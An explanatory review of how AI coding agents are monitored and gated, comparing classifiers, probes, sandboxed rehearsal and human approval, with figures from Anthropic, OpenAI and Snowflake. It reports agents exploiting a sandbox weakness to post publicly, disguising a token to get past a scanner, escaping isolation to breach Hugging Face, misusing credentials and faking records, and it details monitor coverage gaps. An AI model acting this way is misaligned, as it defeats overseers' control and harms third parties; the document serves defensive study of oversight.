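Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% miss rate with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. They also used a language model to judge the actions, though a person who labelled a random sample of 50 agreed with it on 44. The test shows that auto mode's miss rate can be several times higher on ambiguous requests, but it doesn't measure how often real users make such requests.

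### What the reviewer needs to see

A costlier reviewer can't make up for missing evidence. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that test clients' computer systems for security weaknesses. Each client specifies which systems the agent may attack, so the same command can be permitted on one machine and forbidden on another. Professional testers labelled 4,897 tool calls and found that 7.7% went out of bounds. When the researchers gave a model general rules but not the user's request, its recall (the share of out-of-bounds calls it caught) fell almost to zero.

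In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, a version of the classifier that read only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate of the versions tried, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Probably neither this classifier nor Caldwell's judges could tell what the user had authorised. The judges let almost everything through, while the classifier, which is prompted to presume that actions are unauthorised, blocked too much.

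The best model in the *ScopeJudge* test, the open-weight GLM-5.2, scored 0.66 on F1, which combines recall and precision. The best proprietary model scored 0.60 and cost about three times as much per call. The professional testers set a reference score of only 0.78, because they didn't always agree on what was out of bounds.

These scores would be lower where violations are rarer. For example, a judge with 66% recall and 66% precision on this dataset, and therefore an F1 of 0.66, would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If violations fell from 7.7% of calls to one in 1,000, only about 2% of the judge's flags would be correct.

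Sometimes even the user's request and the full command aren't enough to judge whether the command is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a standard command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the temporary files, and in another it also removes the source code and its history.

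Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a model a short report of the effects. If the model approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, each paired with a safe task that had the same request and command:

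| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Giving the model more context or predicted effects reduced the harm, but it still blocked more than half of the safe tasks. It could tell safe tasks from dangerous ones only when it was given the observed effects.

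The report raised the cost of model calls only slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019 per task, on a separate set of 682 coding tasks. Running each approved command in isolation took about half a second.

A weaker model benefited less. With the report, it wrongly blocked 4.9% of the safe tasks instead of 53.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm didn't fall (25.5% without the report and 33.3% with it). The method also works only if the system can contain and reverse an action's effects, so it can't safely rehearse actions such as deleting a branch on a shared server.

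Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode. On the 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% of runs without approval. On the tasks with hidden harm, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the safe tasks. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results don't directly measure Anthropic's product. They also ran each task only once, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent.

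The fairest comparison replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the same agent and approving model. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the coding tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden harm. This suggests that the missing evidence was the main obstacle on the hidden-harm tasks and explains a smaller part of the harm on the coding tasks.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given its classifier more evidence: whether code is going to a public or private repository and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, what that work is. It also reports that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

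Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The 7% can't replace the earlier 17% miss rate, because the synthetic attacks were deliberate, while the 52 real cases were mostly an agent trying too hard to help.

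### Cheaper screens for harmful conversations

Anthropic has also tested cascades on conversations, using classifiers that look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The error rates don't apply to agents' actions, but the costs are a good test of the cascade formula.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several screens for prompts about biological weapons. One was an activation probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as its input. Because the model already produces this activity when it runs, the researchers estimated that the probe adds only about 0.1% to the model's computation. The best kind of probe at this level performed somewhere between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9%. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier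 added about 4% and worked about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%. These percentages are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

The way a probe combines its readings matters for long texts. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because averaging over a long input can dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage. A probe that used the highest value of a running average did better. An agent's trajectory can be much longer than a prompt, so a monitor that averages over all of it could have the same weakness.

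When the researchers put their best screens in front of a full-sized classifier, the total cost fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the classifier alone. This is consistent with the recall formula because the researchers compared the systems at equal false-positive rates. If the screen and the reviewer make different mistakes, the screen removes many of the reviewer's false alarms. The reviewer can then flag more readily and catch more real cases without raising the overall false-positive rate.

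Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed the approach into a system for real traffic:

| System | Computing cost relative to the previous version | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the full conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
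| Cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the screen cost about a third as much as the reviewer and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the reviewer's cost. The screen accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the full-conversation classifier, but a factor of three of that reduction came from a newer reviewer model and other engineering improvements.

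The screen accounted for 77% of the compute, so passing on fewer conversations could save little more. The researchers therefore replaced it with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula predicts a total of 0.055 times the reviewer's compute, nearly an eightfold reduction, and the researchers measured a reduction of about eightfold. The new total was about one-fortieth of the compute used by the full-conversation classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the company's first generation of classifiers.

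The final system flagged 0.05% of a month's real traffic, or one conversation in 2,000. The base rate limits precision here too. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, at most one flag in 50 could be correct.

The final score in this system is a weighted average of the probe's score and the reviewer's, with slightly more weight on the probe. Mistakes overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and combining the first pair improved accuracy more than combining the second. This is direct evidence, at least for conversations, that adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another of the same kind.

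People who deliberately tried to defeat these systems still succeeded occasionally, and an attempt that gets past the screen never reaches the reviewer.

### Probes on agents

Probes would suit agents well because they could run at every step with almost no delay. *MCAIR* (2026) uses them to detect unfaithful behaviour by agents. Scoring a step took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, while a call to a language model as judge took about one to three seconds. The judge used about 1,200 tokens per run when it read only the final answer, and about 5,000 or more when it read the whole trajectory. *MCAIR* doesn't measure dangerous actions, so it supports the claim that probes add little delay but doesn't show what share of dangerous actions they would catch.

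A probe may also have lower recall when an agent makes an honest mistake. In the tests on conversations, the model was processing harmful material, which could leave traces in its internal activity. An agent that believes the user wants the remote branches deleted may process the command as routine, leaving little for a probe to detect. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, so developers who access the model through a provider's service depend on the provider to offer one.

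False alarms accumulate over a run, so a probe that can stop the agent at every step needs a stricter threshold than one that runs once. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses a series of probes to end runs that are likely to fail, saving the computation the rest of each run would take. It sets the thresholds jointly to control the share of successful runs that survive all the checks.

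## Evidence from deployed systems and human reviewers

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on most plans. To support the change, it published figures from real use and an experiment that compared people with auto mode's classifier on the same dangerous commands. OpenAI and the data company Snowflake have also described how they monitor agents internally. These accounts cover problems that the experiments so far did not, such as reviewers who get tired and alerts that arrive when nobody is on duty.

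### People and auto mode on the same commands

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

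The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

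If either auto mode or a person could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they caught, which would take about 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

The table also directly measures correlated misses. If the testers' misses were independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6. If each tester's prompt counts as a separate trial, a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. People and classifiers work very differently, but they seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how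 many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two deceptive ones could explain the result.

The outcome also depends on who makes the final decision. If auto mode had only advised the testers, and they had judged the commands as they did in the study, the pair would have stopped only the 137 commands that both blocked, or 13%. A warning would presumably have made people look harder, but the experiment didn't test that.

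The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, auto mode missed 70% of the unauthorised changes it checked. The study also gave people little chance to use their main advantage, which is knowing what they meant and which files matter to them. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

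Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so the experiment compares recall without holding false alarm rates equal. This difference probably doesn't change which check did better, because auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, while ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although part of it could come from differences between testers, since people who approve prompts without reading them will reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

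Reviewer fatigue violates the interval formula's assumption that a check's recall is the same however often it runs. If recall r falls from 17% to 5%, 1/r − 1/2 rises from 5.4 to 19.5. A fresh reviewer could therefore spend about 3.6 times as long on each prompt as a tired one at the same total cost per step. Asking human reviewers less often can improve each answer as well as save time.

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans.

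That may be true, but users also normally reject a plan when they want a different approach, and a plan contains many decisions. If a plan has 16 decisions and a user independently objects to each one 3% of the time, the user will object to at least one decision in 39% of plans, even if each decision gets no more attention than a single command. The rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure how often people notice danger. A better test would hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many testers object to it.

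The drop within sessions is stronger evidence that frequent questions weaken human review, because it was measured on responses to dangerous commands. It doesn't show that people would catch more if they reviewed a few large decisions instead. Approving a plan also can't cover actions the agent adds later. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that serve real customers).

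People also react to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Many dangerous commands would never produce a prompt, so human approval may catch even less in practice than the 13.6% in the experiment.

### Harm in flagged sessions

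Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

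This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work or know the tool better. They may also give the agent longer jobs with more chances to cause harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. It also supplied the data and the grading model, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

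The number of blocks is also inconclusive. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same result if the classifier checked about 26 harmless actions per session.

Individual cases better show how much harm a block can prevent. Inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. One such catch could outweigh many false alarms, though Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

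The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent evidence that it can resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package if a project's instructions present it as a normal part of running the tests.

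Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well three Claude models resist prompt injection. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. But even with no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds.

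### OpenAI's move from reporting to pausing

OpenAI's monitoring changed in 2026 from reviewing finished work to intervening while agents run. In March, the company said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, reviewed everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. People received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. This was close to a thorough review of every trajectory, but it happened after the session ended, so it could only report problems.

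Besides the risk of correlated misses, a model might choose not to report another copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher said that several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory for this reason.

By July, OpenAI had tested an internal model that could work alone for very long periods, and had paused access to it after new kinds of failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two cases. In one, the model was supposed to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. In the other, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an access token, and the model disguised the token to get it through.

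OpenAI concluded that judging actions one at a time was no longer enough, so it added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The user then examines what happened and decides whether the agent should continue. People may take a pause more seriously than a permission prompt because it is much rarer and comes with a warning. However, OpenAI gives no figures for how often users resume a session they should have stopped.

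To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it replayed or what share the monitor caught.

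In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to withdraw the model for further testing but objected to the broader approach of repeatedly patching the latest problem, which he compared to sitting on a time bomb. His objection also applies to the replay test, since a monitor designed around known failures may do much worse on new ones.

The incident that led to the largest changes happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not active in those evaluations. Better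 recall would therefore have made no difference.

OpenAI announced wider monitoring on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the system covered all training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models use. Developers rarely publish such figures for monitoring at this scale. The increase is much smaller than in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, where adding a planner and a verifier at least doubled token use. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that a large developer can monitor agents closely without doubling the computation it uses.

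### Four layers of review

On 29 October, OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which sets out a cascade with four layers. NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe how they work:

| Layer | Checker | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the agent's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
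| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, and evidence it tests by running code in isolation |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system records and information from earlier incidents |

OpenAI sets the probes to flag readily, accepting many false alarms at this stage. It isn't yet sure that they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. As the earlier calculation showed, an audit of this size finds recurring faults only slowly.

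The audit may account for a large share of the reviewer's work. OpenAI doesn't publish how much activity its probes flag, but the probe in Anthropic's conversation cascade sent about 5.5% of traffic for further review. At that rate, a 5% audit would nearly double what the reviewing model reads, from 5.5% of activity to 10.2%.

Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the most advanced models and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model without being screened by the probes. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, which could mean that they would flag so much of this work that screening it would save little. Because the probes don't screen this work, their misses can't keep a problem in it from reaching the reviewing model.

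OpenAI's most sensitive work gets a fairly costly check by the reviewing model at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context, rather than on every action. Checking at each summary makes sense because a summary can drop details a reviewer would need. But a turn can last a long time, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

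The investigating agent has two versions. One looks for security incidents that may need a quick response, such as an escape from a sandbox, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. The second version lets OpenAI use flags that don't justify an alarm.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI also found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. OpenAI says part of this advantage came from a prompt optimised for Sol, and it gives no detection rates. The result favours a stronger reviewer, but doesn't show whether the extra detections were worth the extra tokens.

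False alarms still limit what the system can do, and the main constraint at this stage is people's time, even with OpenAI's computing resources. The system can alert someone at any hour only about training of the most advanced models. Alerts on other work are restricted to office hours, and alerts on internal Codex traffic are switched off.

The monitors also run alongside training without delaying it, and a flag doesn't change the model's reward. OpenAI's earlier research found that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them. Leaving the reward alone reduces that risk, but most flagged behaviour then continues until a person steps in or the run pauses automatically. In August, The Next Web reported that a run would stop if staff couldn't clear a flag within 30 minutes. In October, Diario TI reported that OpenAI was still working on such a safeguard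 for critical alerts.

### A replay and a live escape

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that it believes this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents.

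OpenAI expanded the system after studying the incident, so the replay shows that the system can now catch a case OpenAI already knew about. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. The replay measures when the alert would have arrived, but not whether its recipients would have understood it and acted correctly.

The September case is better evidence because it was new and happened during live training. A model found a way to send messages to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

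These results cover only two cases, both from OpenAI, and both involve harm that took time to develop. A 15-minute delay is short compared with the 30 hours the agents took to reach Hugging Face, but far too long to stop an agent from deleting a branch. In September, the model had already reached the internet when the alarm came.

### What outside reviewers found

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't apply directly to the four-layer version.

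Several weaknesses were found, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. A gap like this limits recall however good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions in the traffic it reads, but a tenth of the traffic never reaches it. If dangerous actions are equally common throughout, it catches only 81% of them overall.

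According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. Diario TI later reported that one fix was still in progress and that METR had corrected its summary. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The review is stronger evidence than a company's own account, but outsiders can't check much of it.

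Anthropic's internal monitoring has had similar problems. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that an outside reviewer from METR found gaps in the monitoring in March, and that Anthropic checks some of its traffic only by sampling well under 1%. Its agents' unauthorised actions during cybersecurity evaluations occurred in traffic that is checked only this way. Even if Anthropic sampled 1% and caught every fault in the sample, a recurring fault would need to occur about 300 times to have a 95% chance of being detected.

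OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, as well as most other uses of its most advanced models. It had also cut off the training of these models from the live internet, so it now relies less on monitors to detect an escape.

### The work that flags create

Snowflake has published unusually clear figures for what happens after a monitor raises a flag. Its detector reads agents' whole trajectories, mainly to find people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that it had flagged in the company's internal data:

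| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The reviewers examined 29 sessions for every case they confirmed. If each review took 15 minutes, the whole set would take about 150 hours, or more than seven hours per confirmed case. Even if all the uncertain cases were real, only 8% of the flags would be correct. Most false alarms were ordinary engineering and security work that looked risky, such as checking permissions. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence could replace knowing what the person was allowed to do.

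Snowflake doesn't present these figures as the detector's accuracy in normal use. The 21 confirmed cases also include attempts that other controls had already blocked, so they are not a count of harms the detector prevented.

Snowflake describes a cascade in which a small model screens each trajectory and a reasoning model reviews the flagged ones with more context. In a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by normal development work that resembled network scanning.

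The system now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. Even at this low rate, reviewing 36 flags at 15 minutes each would take nine hours, slightly more than one person's working day. If only 3.4% of the flags were correct, as in the earlier review, that person would find about one real case a day. A monitor that checked every action separately could produce enough flags to occupy several full-time reviewers.

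### Harms that nobody detected

Deployed systems record only what they catch, so misses have to be found another way. To look for misses in its trial, Snowflake had three reasoning models read every trajectory, including the ones its system had cleared, and sent disagreements to people. This method can't reveal a harmful trajectory that all three models considered safe.

Anthropic's tester experiment shows that comparing two checks can badly underestimate how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches. If the catches are independent, the total is roughly the first catch times the second, divided by the number of animals in both. Suppose the experimenters had used this method because they didn't know how many commands were dangerous. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, auto mode caught 937, and 137 were in both groups, so the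 estimated total would be 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. The two checks together caught 943, which would leave about 35 missed by both. The actual number missed by both was 110, more than three times the estimate, because the checks tended to miss the same commands.

Anthropic could count all 110 dangerous commands only because the vendor had planted them. In real traffic, nobody knows how many there are. OpenAI said it saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks after it restored access to its long-running model. This is only modestly reassuring, because the true number is unknown, the period was short, and OpenAI depended on the same monitors and users to notice a problem.

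OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its production data depends on what its monitors can detect and what work its staff give the models. A rare failure may appear only after long observation. Blocking an action also hides what the agent would have done next, so a safeguard that prevents harm can make it harder to learn how dangerous the agent is.

A fall in flags is also hard to interpret. It may mean that a new model behaves better, that people are giving it easier tasks, or that it reveals less in its reasoning. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

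OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computation to provoke misbehaviour in other agents, changing the task after each attempt, so that they find failures that normal traffic may never show. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. They can uncover kinds of failure that no monitor has flagged, but their results don't show how often those failures happen in ordinary work, because the auditors search for conditions that cause trouble.

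## Design choices that lower the cost of checking

Besides checking less often, developers can lower the cost of checking by using ordinary code for some of the work. For checks that still need a model, they can provide better evidence, use fewer tokens or choose a smaller model. Each choice involves a tradeoff, which developers can measure with planted test cases.

### Settle with code what code can settle

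Althoubi built a checker for shell commands that doesn't use a model. The shell's own parser tests whether the command is well formed, and a lookup tests whether the program exists on the machine. A third test compares the command's options with the program's help text. Once the checker has stored those options, it takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

| Tests used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
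|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but ignoring ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false alarms came from real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests letting the syntax and program tests block a command, while the option test only warns the agent.

The recall figures depend on how Althoubi built the benchmark. It contains equal numbers of four kinds of error, so a checker that catches every error of two kinds and misses the rest has exactly 50% recall. Ignoring ambiguous options did not lower recall because none of the planted errors involved them. Agents' real mistakes may be very different. Althoubi collected only 42 commands from a Claude model, and all were valid.

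The checker also tests only whether a command can run as written. A correctly typed command to delete a shared branch would pass all three tests, so the 95.8% figure is not evidence that the checker catches dangerous actions.

An agent can also avoid silently corrupting files, without an extra model call, by quoting the exact text it wants to replace. Edits in this format never went to the wrong place, because they failed with an error if the text didn't match. When edits identified their target by line number, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Quoting makes the agent retry more often, though, because exact matching succeeded in only 17.6% of trials after the file had changed.

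### Which rules suit code

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Using a model to compare the dates wastes tokens, but using code to decide what is material is worse, because the code may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice the error.

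Models are bad at sorting rules into these two groups. Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions from regulations, an agent's rules and other sources. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but disagreed on 65% of the conditions from the EU AI Act. The direction of their errors also varied by source. GPT-4o assigned to code only 1% of the conditions that needed judgement in the regulations, but 71% of those in a deployed credit agent's rules.

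Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules are harder to check with code than they sound. One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Code can easily read the field, but the agent writes it, so checking it would only confirm the agent's own claim.

Rhodes tried two ways to sort the credit agent's 73 conditions more safely:

| Use code if | Conditions sent to code | Of these, conditions that needed judgement |
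|---|---|---|
| All four models agree that code is enough | 41 | 7 |
| The code passes a set of tests | 20 | 3 |

The tests require the code to rely on records the agent can't alter, to respond when those records change, and to give the same answer when someone rewords them. The tests halved the saving in model calls and barely changed the error rate (17% against 15%). The sample is small and the models are old, but the result gives little reason to let models do the sorting. A team with a few dozen rules can sort them by hand once, but that becomes impractical when thousands of rules come from outside regulators.

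When a rule suits code, a model can be far less reliable than a program at applying it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether monitors noticed an assistant giving a customer someone else's data. In the easiest cases, the value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program was right every time, while nine models averaged 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a related test, telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A specific instruction is a cheap improvement when code isn't practical, but it helps only with faults the developer has thought of.

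### Better evidence instead of more text

Caper, a system from Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before approving it. It also gives the approving model less to read. The full record of what a command did had a median size of 62.5 KB, and Caper reduces it to a report of about 0.9 KB that lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, reads of protected files, and output. In one task, a routine database migration also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command.

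On the tasks with hidden harm, Caper did even better when the model was given only the command and the report, without the conversation. Harm occurred in 1.0% of dangerous tasks, down from 7.8%, and the model blocked no safe ones. The conversation didn't help here because no reasonable request would have included the hidden damage. It matters much more when permission depends on what the user asked for, as in the security tests by Caldwell and colleagues, where judges that weren't given the user's request caught almost nothing.

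On the 682 ordinary coding tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper, compared with 19.7% without approval and between 14.8% and 21.2% with six other systems. The share of tasks completed without harm fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper, because the agent declined or paused more often.

The report accounted for only $0.002 of the $0.019 cost of a task. Most of the rest was spent on the approving model, since a task without approval cost $0.006. Asking a model about every command roughly tripled the cost, so a developer would save more by asking about fewer commands than by leaving out the report.

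A program can also behave differently once it leaves the sandbox, for example by delaying the damage. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who try this.

Some questions need evidence from a second run. Xu tested whether monitors could tell if another customer's data had affected an answer. The models scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, when they had to predict how the assistant would have answered with that data changed. Their score rose to 90.0% when software reran the request with the changed data and they had a rule for comparing the two answers. The second run roughly doubles the tokens used for the request, but more reasoning about the original answer couldn't have provided the same evidence.

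### Smaller checking models

Small checkers can be fast enough to run at every step. *AgentRedBench* (2026) presents AgentRedGuard, a model with 142 million parameters that scans tool results for attacks on an ordinary processor. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares a checker that explains its verdict with Llama Guard 3, which gives only a label. Zheng and colleagues also timed the step-by-step checker in *StepGuard*. The last column multiplies each time by 200:

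| Checker | Time per check | Output | Time for 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard | 0.04 seconds | Label | 8 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 seconds | About 3 tokens | 30 seconds |
| StepGuard | 0.60 seconds | About 196 tokens | 2 minutes |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 seconds | About 78 tokens | 5 minutes |

The times come from different hardware and inputs, so they are only a rough guide. Safety Sentry's longer verdict includes a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the user. With a bare label, the person handling the alarm has to work out what went wrong from the whole record.

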